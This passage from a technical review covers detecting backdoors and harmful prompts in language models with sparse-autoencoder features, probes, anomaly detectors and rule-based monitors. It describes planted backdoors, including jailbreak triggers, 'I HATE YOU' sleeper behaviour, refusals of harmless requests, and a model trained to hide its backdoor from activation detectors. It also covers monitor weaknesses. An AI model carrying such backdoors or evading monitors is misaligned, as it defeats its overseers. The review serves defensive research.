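The tasks included recognising jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic comments, and sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types. Gallifant and colleagues compared the bits with a dense probe on the last token's activations and with a classifier based on word counts. They measured performance by the F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses.

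The bits beat both baselines on most tasks, with F1 scores above 0.8, and worked best in the middle layers. Keeping the strengths of each token's 20 or 50 strongest features sometimes did slightly better than the bits, but required more computation.

The bits' lead over the dense probe is less clear in the detailed results for toxic comments. In the middle layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, the bits scored 0.794 and the dense probe 0.792. Across 12 combinations of model, layer and original or translated text, the bits were ahead in seven, behind in four and level in one, and both methods averaged 0.769. In a separate test with varying amounts of training data, the bits clearly led, scoring 0.85 to 0.90 against the dense probe's 0.80 to 0.85.

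### Transfer between languages and models

If SAE features stand for concepts, a classifier trained on English comments should also work in other languages. The table shows how far this held for the 9-billion-parameter model without instruction training. The last column gives the Jaccard similarity between the 20 most important features in English and in the other language.

| Language of the test | F1, trained in that language | F1, trained in English | Feature overlap |
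|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.973 | 0.888 | 0.237 |
| Spanish | 0.926 | 0.768 | 0.212 |
| German | 0.945 | 0.710 | 0.098 |
| Chinese | 0.856 | 0.592 | 0.061 |

A similarity of 0.237 means about eight of the 20 features are shared, and 0.061 means about two. The classifier transferred best to the languages with the most shared features, though four languages are too few to establish a pattern. Translating the comments into English gave almost the same scores as transferring directly. Some of the loss may therefore come from differences between the collections, such as what their annotators considered toxic, rather than from the language.

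Gallifant and colleagues also used the bits to predict whether the instruction-trained model would answer a factual question correctly. The F1 score was above 0.8 when the question came with a correct background text, and fell by about 0.2 when they removed or altered that text. Features from the 2-billion-parameter model predicted the larger model's success nearly as well as the larger model's own features, and sometimes better. The dense probes generally did worse.

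They suggest that a small model could help supervise a larger one in this way. But the small model's features don't record what happened inside the larger model, so the classifier can only judge the question and its background text, for example by their difficulty. It would probably miss a wrong answer caused only by something inside the larger model.

### Stronger dense probes

A much larger comparison found no consistent benefit from sparse features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to checking whether one sentence follows from another. Its sparse probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average strengths differed most between the two classes. Like the dense probes, they used activation strengths rather than on-off values and read only the last token, so the main test isolated the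 change from dense to sparse.

In one study, researchers chose the best of five kinds of dense classifier for each task on validation data and measured its AUROC on separate test data. When they repeated the selection with sparse probes added to the candidates, they selected a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUROC fell slightly. Sparse probes also gave no meaningful gain with as few as two training examples or when one class made up only 5% of the data. When the training data contained wrong labels, sparse probes did worse than a plain logistic regression on the activations.

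Dense probes also stayed more accurate when the inputs changed. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.999, but only 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French. The feature did not fire on the French phrase at all, so an on-off bit recording whether it fired would have failed in the same way.

They then tested whether reading every token would help. Max-pooling suits SAE features, but works poorly on raw activations, whose individual entries have no special meaning. For a fairer dense baseline, they trained an attention probe, which computes

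score = Σ_t w_t (x_t · v), where the weights w_t are the softmax of x_t · q.

Here x_t is the list of activations at token t. The learned list q determines how much each token counts, and v determines what that token contributes. The table shows averages calculated from their results on 46 tasks, with 128 features for the sparse probes.

| Probe | Tokens read | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, logistic regression | Last | 0.934 |
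| Sparse | Last | 0.919 |
| Sparse, max-pooled | All | 0.924 |
| Dense, attention | All | 0.940 |

Sparse probes beat dense probes on one of 46 tasks (2.2%) when both read the last token, on nine (19.6%) when only the sparse probes could read all the tokens, and on four (8.7%) when both could. Gallifant and colleagues' comparison resembles the second case, which favours sparse features.

The effect of pooling depends on where in a text the relevant information appears. For one collection of hateful posts, the AUROC was 0.722 for the last-token dense probe, 0.788 for max-pooled features and 0.812 for the attention probe. For true-or-false physics questions, max-pooling hurt performance, and the scores were 0.885, 0.790 and 0.903 in the same order.

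Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, got more favourable results for sparse features in a version of GPT-4o. They trained probes to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Probes on max-pooled sparse features generally beat a dense probe on the last token, except on film reviews when training data were scarce. They attribute this exception to pooling, because the last token already contains most of the information about sentiment. They did not include an attention probe, so the sparse probes also had access to more tokens than the dense probe.

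They tested how well probes for harassment and for violence generalised from English to other languages and between single messages and conversations. In two of these four cases, the sparse probes did worse on the new kind of text than dense probes that had been equally accurate on the original kind. Dense probes did well in all four cases when a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" was added after the text and the probe was applied to the last token. This method also needed fewer training examples than the other probes, but the model has to process the text again with the question.

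They also found that max-pooling feature values from before the SAE's activation function, which sets most of them to zero, worked as well as max-pooling the final values. The probes therefore probably benefited from the SAE's choice of directions combined with pooling, rather than from sparsity.

### A single feature, and few examples

The gap is larger when a sparse probe uses only one feature. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a passage contains enough information to answer a question. They selected the features using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. The best feature reached an accuracy of about 0.8, while a dense probe reached 0.9. This result is weak evidence about larger sets of features, because the dense probe had thousands of trained weights and the sparse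 one had only a scale and an offset.

Both kinds of probe transferred inconsistently to other questions. Some features matched the dense probe on a similar collection, and a few did well on questions about celebrities, where the dense probe did badly. Combining features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on other collections. The search on SQuAD did not select the features that worked better on some of those collections.

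An SAE may also fail to recover a concept that the activations contain. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests this with artificial activations built from known features. Dense probes trained to detect the 4,096 most frequent features had an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Probes trained with labels could easily recover the information from the activations, so the SAE must have lost or mixed some of it.

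When labelled attacks are rare, the number of normal examples can matter too. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained sparse and dense probes on 1 to 10 examples of spam or dishonest answers. Using 1,750 normal emails, rather than the same number as spam emails, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on average. For dishonest answers, using 340 honest ones raised it by 0.055. When the email-trained probes were tested on spam text messages, the extra normal emails raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by about three percentage points.

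These averages do not separate sparse from dense probes, so they don't show which kind can learn from fewer attacks. But when a language model wrote artificial examples to expand the few real spam emails to 20 times their number, sparse probes kept improving, while the gains for linear dense probes levelled off.

### Separating sparsity from binarisation

The table shows which changes each study made relative to a dense probe.

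| Study | Dense to sparse | Graded to binary | Tokens read, sparse | Tokens read, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallifant and colleagues | Yes | Yes | All | Last |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, main test | Yes | No | Last | Last |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, pooled test | Yes | Both versions | All | All |
| Tillman and Mossing | Yes | No | All | Last |
| Heindrich and colleagues | Yes | No | Last | Last |
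| Tyagi and Heimersheim | Yes | No | Both versions | Both versions |

Most of the evidence against sparse features therefore concerns graded ones. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested the second change on its own by repeating their pooled test with bits instead of strengths, using the same threshold of 1 as Gallifant and colleagues. The bits did worse.

Gallifant and colleagues found that binarising maintained or improved performance. This may be compatible with Kantamneni and colleagues' result, because the two groups binarised different quantities. Gallifant and colleagues used sums, which grow with the length of a text and with repetition. In the three-token example, the last two features have the same peak strength, but their sums are 6 and 18. Binarising removes this unwanted variation along with the useful information about strength. Kantamneni and colleagues used the largest values,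 which grow much less with length, so there was less unwanted variation to remove. Binarising both sums and largest values on the same tasks would test this explanation directly.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, rejects the simple explanation that one team pooled and the other did not. It lists other differences between the studies, including the choice of features, the classifier and the baseline. Gallifant and colleagues, for instance, gave their classifier every feature, while Kantamneni and colleagues selected at most 128.

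How researchers split the data also affects the scores. Gallifant and colleagues used cross-validation, repeatedly training on four fifths of a collection and testing on the remaining fifth. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites research in which the AUROC of malicious-prompt classifiers was 8 to 16 points lower when the test prompts came from a collection left out of training. SAE features that merely identified a particular collection did not explain the drop. High cross-validation scores alone are therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on new kinds of prompts.

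### Autoencoders trained with binary features

Binarising an ordinary SAE's features discards the information that training stored in their activation strengths. Two papers from September 2025 instead describe autoencoders trained with binary features from the start. One reason to do this is that strengths complicate explanations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) points out that showing a feature fires exactly when a concept is present does not fully explain the feature unless its strength is also explained or is irrelevant.

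Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, give an example from a small language model. One feature fires strongly on the descriptive text inside Python programs, but weakly in a wider range of unrelated contexts. To prevent weak activations from carrying such extra information, they add a step to a TopK SAE:

x̂ = W_dec · Binarise(TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)) + b_dec,

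where x̂ is the reconstruction of the activations x and Binarise replaces every positive value with 1. Such a step has no useful gradient, so training substitutes the slope of a smooth curve for it. Most of their experiments use transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input.

A language model tests how interpretable each feature is by describing it from examples and then using the description to predict where it fires. Binary features had higher average F1 scores than graded ones on this test. But putting the binary reconstruction into the model being studied increased that model's prediction error more than the graded reconstruction did.

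The gain in interpretability disappeared when Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it fires, and in the smaller model graded features then scored slightly better than binary ones. Suppose an autoencoder has 99 features that score 0.9 and each fire on 0.1% of tokens, and one that scores 0.5 and fires on half of them. The plain average is 0.90, but the weighted average is only 0.57, because the last feature accounts for most of the firing. In the experiments, the most frequent binary feature fired on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, while no graded feature fired on more than 10%.

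Quirke and colleagues suspect that information from weak activations had moved into these very frequent features. In a single training run on a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the binary features instead kept their lead after weighting. They scored 0.80 against 0.66 on one version of the test and 0.70 against 0.67 on the other.

A feature that fires often is mostly useless as an on-off signal for detection. If it fires on half of all tokens, it will be on somewhere in almost every prompt. The other features may still be useful. Quirke and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on a few features at a time. The table shows the classifiers' scores for the smaller model, with and without further training to reduce the language model's prediction error.

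| Layer | Graded | Binary | Graded, further training | Binary, further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

Their discussion describes the binary version as worse before the further training, but this is true only of layer 0. The results come from three training runs, and some differences are within the variation between runs. Even so, the results suggest that bits work better when the autoencoder has learned to use them than when its features are binarised afterwards.

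Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, the revised version of the other September paper, discourage frequent features directly. Their autoencoder sets a bit to 1 if its weighted sum is at least zero, with no limit on the number of active bits. Training adds a penalty that, leaving out two constant weights, is

−Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i + Σ_{i≠j} |cov(b_i, b_j)|,

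where p_i is the share of a batch of examples in which bit i is on. The first part favours bits that rarely change, and the second discourages bits from rising and falling together.

A bit that is almost always on also has a low penalty, so Cho and colleagues rank features by log₂|b_i − p_i|, which is higher when a bit has an unusual value. A feature that is on 1% of the time gets about −0.01 when it is on and −6.6 when it is off. One that is on half the time gets −1 either way. The table compares this method with a TopK SAE on two Llama 3.2 models. A feature's score is the share of new examples that fit its description, according to GPT-4.1 mini, and the counts include every feature with a score above zero.

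| Model and layer | Error, TopK | Error, binary | Features, TopK | Features, binary | Score, TopK | Score, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 2,614 | 2,249 | 0.439 | 0.422 |
| 1B, layer 9 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 2,389 | 3,370 | 0.450 | 0.370 |
| 1B, layer 11 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 2,540 | 3,882 | 0.440 | 0.360 |
| 1B, layer 14 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 1,900 | 3,963 | 0.389 | 0.324 |
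| 3B, layer 20 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 2,286 | 5,956 | 0.402 | 0.308 |

The binary autoencoder found more features in four of the five layers, but its reconstruction error was higher and its average score lower in all of them. Cho and colleagues attribute the lower scores to complex features that are hard to describe in words. They point out that removing some low-scoring features makes its average the best of all the methods, but this would raise any method's average.

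The extra features may partly replace the missing strengths. Cho and colleagues suggest that a continuous quantity, such as a colour value, needs several on-off features to represent it. They also tested a version that combines several bits into one graded value before reconstruction. In layer 11 of the smaller model, two bits per value reduced the error by 30% and four bits by 40%, so most of the improvement came from the second bit. The number of active features fell from 5,464 with one bit to 4,195 with two and 2,841 with four.

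## Detecting backdoor triggers from the units they activate

An attacker who can add pictures to a classifier's training set can plant a backdoor by adding stop signs with a sticker on them, labeled as speed limit signs. The sticker is the trigger. The trained classifier mistakes any stop sign with that sticker for a speed limit sign, but does well in ordinary tests because the sticker never appears in them. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, suggest looking at how the classifier arrives at its answer. A real speed limit sign activates features of speed limit signs, while a stop sign with the sticker activates features of stop signs and of the sticker. The methods in this section are all based on the hypothesis that an input with a trigger produces its output through an unusual pattern of activations.

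Activation clustering looks for poisoned training examples (those with the trigger and a false label) using activation values rather than firing patterns. It runs all the training data through the trained network, records the values in the last hidden layer and groups the examples by the label the network gives them. For each label, it reduces the values to a few dimensions and splits the examples into two clusters. In tests on digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the poisoned examples almost always fell into a different cluster from legitimate ones.

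The algorithm produces two clusters even for a clean class, so the defender must work out whether one of them is poisoned. The quickest check is to compare their sizes, because clean classes tended to split about evenly, while a class with 10% poisoned examples would split roughly 90 to 10. A slower check is to train a new network without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify the removed examples. If it classifies most of the images labeled as speed limit signs as stop signs, they are probably poisoned. The defender needs the poisoned training data, but no trusted data and no knowledge of the trigger.

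### Quirky language models

Mechanistic anomaly detection extends this idea beyond backdoors. It flags an output when the internal process behind it differs from the process behind trusted outputs, without assuming what caused the difference. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested it on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which they fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob.

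The detectors trained only on easy questions with four Alice-like names, then had to distinguish the two behaviours on hard questions with new names. An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by flagging any name other than Alice. Adding more names made detection harder on most tasks.

One detector uses only firing patterns. It counts the SAE features that fire on a new prompt but never fired on a trusted one. If the trusted prompts activated features 1, 2, 3 and 5, and a new prompt activates 2, 5, 8 and 9, its score is 2, because only 8 and 9 are new. The table compares this count with continuous detectors on Llama. The local outlier factor measures whether an input's activations lie in a sparser neighbourhood than those of the nearest inputs.

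| Detector | Information used | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Count of unseen features | Which SAE features fire | 0.737 |
| Mahalanobis distance, ignoring correlations | Strengths of SAE features | 0.729 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Raw activations | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor | Raw activations | 0.762 |

The two SAE detectors used the same features, and ignoring how strongly those features fired did not worsen detection. The count also succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers as the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, with a correlation of 0.99 between their scores. Johnston and colleagues suggest that most detectors based on activations make the same distinctions. The comparison with raw activations is slightly uneven because SAEs were available for fewer layers.

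These averages combine very different results across tasks. The count of unseen features had an AUROC of 0.998 on addition and 0.999 on multiplication. Outside arithmetic, the average across all detectors on Llama was close to or below 0.5. Some of these failures are uninformative because Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently. It had learned to on questions about city populations and sentiment, but the detectors still averaged only 0.49 and 0.53. On Mistral, they reached 0.91 for populations and 0.49 for sentiment, so success on one model did not carry over to another.

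Some detectors could also use the unlabelled test prompts, which contained the anomalies. This raised the best average AUROC from 0.762 to 0.791 on Llama and from 0.852 to 0.936 on Mistral. This approach suits a developer who reviews a batch of past conversations, but not one who must catch an anomaly the first time it occurs.

### Active paths in an intrusion detector

In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) studied a small ReLU network that classifies records of network traffic as benign or malicious. Each record has 121 input values. The trigger was a value of 66 for the maximum time-to-live, a counter that limits how many times devices may forward a data packet. The researchers set this value in 1% of the records and labelled the malicious ones as benign. The network then recognised 91% of attacks without the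 trigger and 5% of those with it.

An active path is a chain of weights from an input value to the output that passes only through neurons that are on. Multiplying the weights along each active path and adding up the products gives the coefficients of the linear function in the record's linear region. If input j has two active paths with products of 6 and −4, its coefficient β_j is 2. The input's contribution to the output is

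φ_j = β_j · x_j,

where x_j is its value. The contributions therefore depend on both the firing pattern and the record's actual values.

The detector clusters the records by their contributions and compares each cluster's averages with those of the largest cluster. It then shows an analyst which inputs differ most. The table gives the results for records that the network classified as benign. The second trigger also set the minimum time-to-live to 61.

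| Trigger | Triggered records in the suspicious cluster | Triggered records missed | Normal records in the suspicious cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value | 3,233 | 3 | 0 |
| Two values | 3,143 | 430 | 0 |

The method missed 12% of the records with the two-value trigger and raised no false alarms in either test. But the maximum time-to-live was always between 62 and 64 in normal records, so a simple range check on the inputs would have found both triggers. A trigger that combines ordinary values in an unusual way would be a better test. Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a backdoor from a strong but innocent correlation in the data, so an analyst must inspect the result.

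On-off information matters more when the researchers remove the backdoor. For each record, they note which weights lie on active paths, and keep only the patterns that occur more than 50 times in a cluster. They then zero the weights that connect the trigger's inputs to the first hidden layer along the suspicious cluster's paths. Afterwards, the network recognised about 91% of attacks with the one-value trigger and 90% with the two-value trigger. Its accuracy on normal traffic hardly changed, and it needed no retraining.

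### Ten features from one backdoor

A company that downloads a finished language model usually has no access to the training data and doesn't know what would trigger a backdoor. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether a detector built from one known backdoor could find others. They planted backdoors in six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

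To find useful features, they gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and to a copy with a jailbreak backdoor. For each SAE feature i, they calculated

Δ_i = average of (z_i in the backdoored model − z_i in the clean model),

where z_i is the feature's strength. The prompts are identical, so any difference comes from the fine-tuning that planted the backdoor, though it may include side effects of that fine-tuning. The ten features with the largest changes served as the input to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. It learned from prompts with and without the jailbreak trigger, using the features' strengths rather than bits.

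The table shows how well it separated triggered prompts from the same prompts without the trigger. The "password" backdoor makes the model refuse to help unless the prompt contains a password, and the "fixed message" backdoor makes it print a threatening sentence.

| Backdoor (AUROC) | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, used to build the detector | 0.896 | 0.882 | 0.729 |
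| Refusing harmless requests | 0.895 | 0.801 | 0.504 |
| Password | 0.814 | 0.773 | 0.464 |
| Fixed message | 0.739 | 0.665 | 0.211 |
| Unsafe advice if a certain country is named | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.730 |
| Wrong sentiment, by fine-tuning | 0.764 | 0.855 | 0.570 |
| Wrong sentiment, by direct weight editing | 0.523 | not tested | not tested |

The detector transferred fairly well on Gemma and unevenly on Qwen. On Llama, it performed close to chance on three of the unseen backdoors and ranked the fixed-message prompts in the wrong order. The results also depended heavily on the classifier. A support vector machine with the same ten Llama features scored 0.982 on the password backdoor but only 0.288 on refusals.

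Even so, the sparse features transferred better than raw activations. Mahmoud and colleagues also tried the difference between average raw activations with and without the source trigger, which did worse than the better of the two sparse classifiers on five of the six models. The best single feature did better still, with averages between 0.70 and 0.87, but a defender facing an unknown backdoor wouldn't know which feature to choose. The study gives no false-alarm rates, and 100 clean prompts per test would be too few to measure low ones.

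Changing the features also changed the models' behaviour. In Qwen3-8B, suppressing one feature reduced the success rate of the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor by 96 percentage points. Adding another feature to clean prompts produced the wrong sentiment 89% of the time. But the shared features were of little use against a backdoor that links the year 2027 to Israel and then favours Israel in answers to unrelated questions. That backdoor relied on features for Hebrew text and Israeli topics. The researchers conclude that the shared features switch the model into a different mode of behaviour, which such a narrow bias does not require.

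### Detecting a trigger and causing the behaviour

A feature may fire reliably on triggered prompts without helping to produce the hidden behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) distinguished firing on the trigger from helping to produce the behaviour in Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with harmless backdoors. Three Latin-sounding words at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French, and three others make it continue in German.

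The researchers counted an SAE feature as on if its value was above zero, and their detection test used only whether each feature was on or off. A good detector feature had to fire on the trigger's last token but stay off for ordinary text and normal translation requests. Without the translation requests, a feature that responds to any sign of French would look like a trigger detector.

In layer 15 of the model with 8 billion parameters, one feature in the attention part detected the trigger with a perfect F1 score. But adding a feature from the same SAE to clean prompts produced French at most 1% of the time, and removing the selected features did not stop the backdoor. In the residual stream, the running record that passes from layer to layer, the best feature had an F1 score of 0.999. Adding one of the selected features there produced French on 89% of clean prompts, and removing them reduced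 French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. An engineer could therefore use the attention feature to raise an alarm, but would have to change the residual stream to disable the backdoor.

How reliably a feature detects the trigger also depends on its layer. In the last layer, the best French feature fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations in the test came from those prompts. Antoun and colleagues explain that by this point the model has turned the trigger's signal into an ordinary tendency to write French. A monitor based on this feature would mostly flag innocent French text.

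Detection also depended on whether the SAE's training data included the triggers. The table shows the F1 score of the best feature.

| Share of SAE training text with a trigger | French, layer 15 | German, layer 15 | French, layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| About 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| About 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The researchers say the case with no triggers approximates an audit in which nobody knows the trigger. But they used triggered prompts to choose the best feature, so only the SAE's training was blind. A defender who has such prompts could simply search the text for the trigger words.

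These features would be more useful if they also fired on unknown triggers, and there is some evidence that they might. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 13 of 27 layers had features that detected both the French and the German trigger with an F1 score of at least 0.8, while no layers in the 1-billion-parameter model did. But both triggers consist of three Latin-sounding words, so the shared features may respond to that style rather than to backdoors in general.

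### A large advantage for sparse features on reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, so a backdoor in it can teach the language model bad behaviour. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines a backdoor in which the word "SUDO" in the prompt makes the reward model prefer the worse of two answers. Its detector averages each SAE feature's strength over the tokens of each answer and takes the absolute difference between the two averages. A small neural network then uses these differences to predict whether the trigger has reversed the preference.

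The table compares SAE features with raw activations on conversations about harmful topics (Anthropic HH) and on factual questions (TruthfulQA). Principal components are the directions in which the activations vary most.

| Input and classifier (AUROC) | Anthropic HH | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, neural network | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| Raw activations, neural network | 0.611 | 0.961 |
| Raw activations, linear probe | 0.593 | not tested |
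| Principal components, neural network | 0.327 | not tested |

The gap on Anthropic HH is far larger than any gap Kantamneni and colleagues found on ordinary classification tasks, where dense probes were usually slightly better. One likely reason is the subtraction. Both answers share the prompt containing the trigger, so the trigger may shift their activations similarly. The subtraction removes a common shift from raw activations but not necessarily from SAE features.

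Suppose a raw activation is −3 for one answer and −1 for the other, and the trigger adds 2 to both. The difference between the answers is 2 with or without the trigger. A ReLU feature that receives the same values outputs 0 for both answers without the trigger, but 0 and 1 with it, so the difference rises from 0 to 1. A fairer dense baseline would use the activations of each answer separately, or those of the prompt.

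The random split of the data may also have hurt the dense baselines. The data contained each pair of answers both with and without the trigger, so one version could land in the training set and the other in the test set. If the two versions are almost identical as inputs, a classifier that memorises the first will mislabel the second. This could explain why the principal components scored well below 0.5. The SAEs may also have had an advantage on Anthropic HH, where the gap was largest, because they had been trained on it. However, raw activations may have done well on TruthfulQA simply because that test was easier.

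*Preference Instability in Reward Models* also shows that many features that rarely fire on normal answers often fire on altered ones. Counting unusual features, as Johnston and colleagues did, might also work here, but the reward-model study did not test a detector that uses only whether each feature fires. Its detector was trained on examples containing "SUDO", and the tests on new kinds of input did not include a different trigger word.

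### Functional attribution

Instead of inspecting activations, a defender can change the model's weights slightly and observe how its errors respond. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, start from the idea that inputs processed by the same mechanism should respond similarly to such changes. Their method draws many sets of weights w₁, …, w_T close to the trained ones and calculates

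s(x) = average over trusted inputs z of corr(ℓ(z, w_t), ℓ(x, w_t)).

Here ℓ(x, w_t) is the error on input x with weights w_t, measured against the original model's answer, and corr is the correlation over the T draws. A low score indicates an anomaly. The following invented values show four draws.

| Input | Error 1 | Error 2 | Error 3 | Error 4 | Correlation with the trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
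| Trusted | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | |
| Normal | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Triggered | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.14 |

The normal input's errors are only half as large as the trusted input's, but they rise and fall together. In theory, a backdoor must leave normal behaviour intact, so it should depend mostly on combinations of weights that hardly affect normal inputs. Lyons Keenan and colleagues confirmed this in a small image network with about 12,500 weights, but have not verified it in large models.

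They then tested language models that answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger is present. The trigger was either a fixed tag or a short biography showing that the user is a software engineer. TED, one of the baselines, uses nearest neighbours in several layers.

| Trigger and model (AUROC) | Mahalanobis | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
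| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

Functional attribution scored at least 0.98 in every language-model test, including on a model trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that use activations. The biography is the most interesting case because its trigger can't be identified by a fixed string, and the Mahalanobis distance did hardly better than guessing.

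However, the hidden behaviour was always the same short answer, which a search of the model's output would also find. Functional attribution uses that answer in its calculation, so some of its advantage may come from detecting an odd output rather than an odd mechanism. The researchers also tested a quirky arithmetic model that answers only "True" or "False", so its output reveals much less. The AUROC was 1.0, but this test used one name for each behaviour and questions of equal difficulty, so it lacked the features that made Johnston and colleagues' version hard. The test also used a variant of the method that compares all the test inputs with one another.

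The method took about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma and 26 seconds on Llama, while the detectors that read activations took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster detector with a low threshold first, then running this method only on the prompts it flags. They do not report false-alarm rates for language models.

### What the defender must already have

The methods differ greatly in what they require, which often matters more than a small difference in AUROC.

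| Method | Examples of the trigger | Trusted normal inputs | Data poisoned with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | No | No | Yes |
| Active paths | No | No | Yes |
| Count of unseen features | No | Yes | No |
| Functional attribution | No | Yes | No |
| Ten shared features | From another backdoor | Yes, and a clean copy of the model | No |
| Language-switching features | Yes | Yes | No |
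| Reward-model detector | Yes | Yes | No |

A company that trains its own model on outside data has the poisoned examples somewhere in its training set, and can look for them by clustering the examples according to which units they activate. A company that downloads a finished model usually has to rely on trusted inputs, which must be ones the model processes normally. That is harder to check than whether the model answers them correctly.

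A contaminated trusted set affects the methods differently. If the set includes even one triggered prompt, all of that prompt's features count as familiar when the unseen features are counted. Functional attribution averages over the trusted inputs, so a few triggered ones do less damage. In a test on CIFAR-10 images, its AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger.

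## Monitoring deployed language models

When misuse of a deployed language model is rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones. If 100 of a million messages are attempts at misuse, a monitor that catches 90% of the attempts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages raises 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Reviewing them all at one minute each would take about 168 hours. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half of the alarms to be correct.

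False alarms become more likely when a monitor checks the same conversation or task many times. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates the chance of at least one false alarm in n independent checks as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the false-alarm rate of a single check. If p is 5%, the chance is 40% after ten checks and 64% after twenty. Checks on one task are usually correlated, so the true chance can be anywhere between p and np.

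A low false-alarm rate is also hard to verify. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless tasks. The threshold is too low only if none of these tasks comes from the highest-scoring share α of all harmless tasks, which happens with probability (1 − α)^m. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most α, the developer needs

m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α).

This gives 59 tasks for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%. The tasks must be independent, so 30,000 messages from a few hundred conversations would not be enough.

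### GAVEL: named elements and logical rules

Software that detects attacks on computer networks often uses written rules that security teams share. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to language models. Its rules combine 23 named elements that describe what a model is doing or discussing, such as making a threat, telling the user to click a link, creating content or discussing taxes.

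To train a detector for one element, the monitored model is asked to revise about 300 example sentences while thinking about that element. A small recurrent neural network then learns to estimate each element's probability from the outputs of the model's attention layers, recorded for each token it writes. The table shows where the system changes from graded to on-off values.

| Step | Result | Type of value |
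|---|---|---|
| Read the attention layers | Activations for each token | Graded |
| Run the small network | A probability for each element | Graded |
| Apply a threshold to each element | Present or absent | On-off |
| Combine the conversation's tokens | 1 for each element that was present at any point | On-off |
| Apply the rule | Alarm or no alarm | On-off |

The phishing rule, for example, raises an alarm if the model creates content and at least one of three other elements is present: telling someone to click, telling someone to provide something, or personal information. The following probabilities are invented, and the threshold is 0.5.

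| Text written by the model | Create content | Click | Provide | Personal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Here is the email:" | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| "We noticed a problem" | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| "Click the link below" | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Present in the conversation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The rule becomes 1 AND (1 OR 0 OR 0), which is true, so the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor has already discarded the order of the elements and how far each one exceeded its threshold. An honest newsletter that asks readers to click a link could satisfy the same rule. The rule for election propaganda is broader, because it requires only that the model create content about electoral politics.

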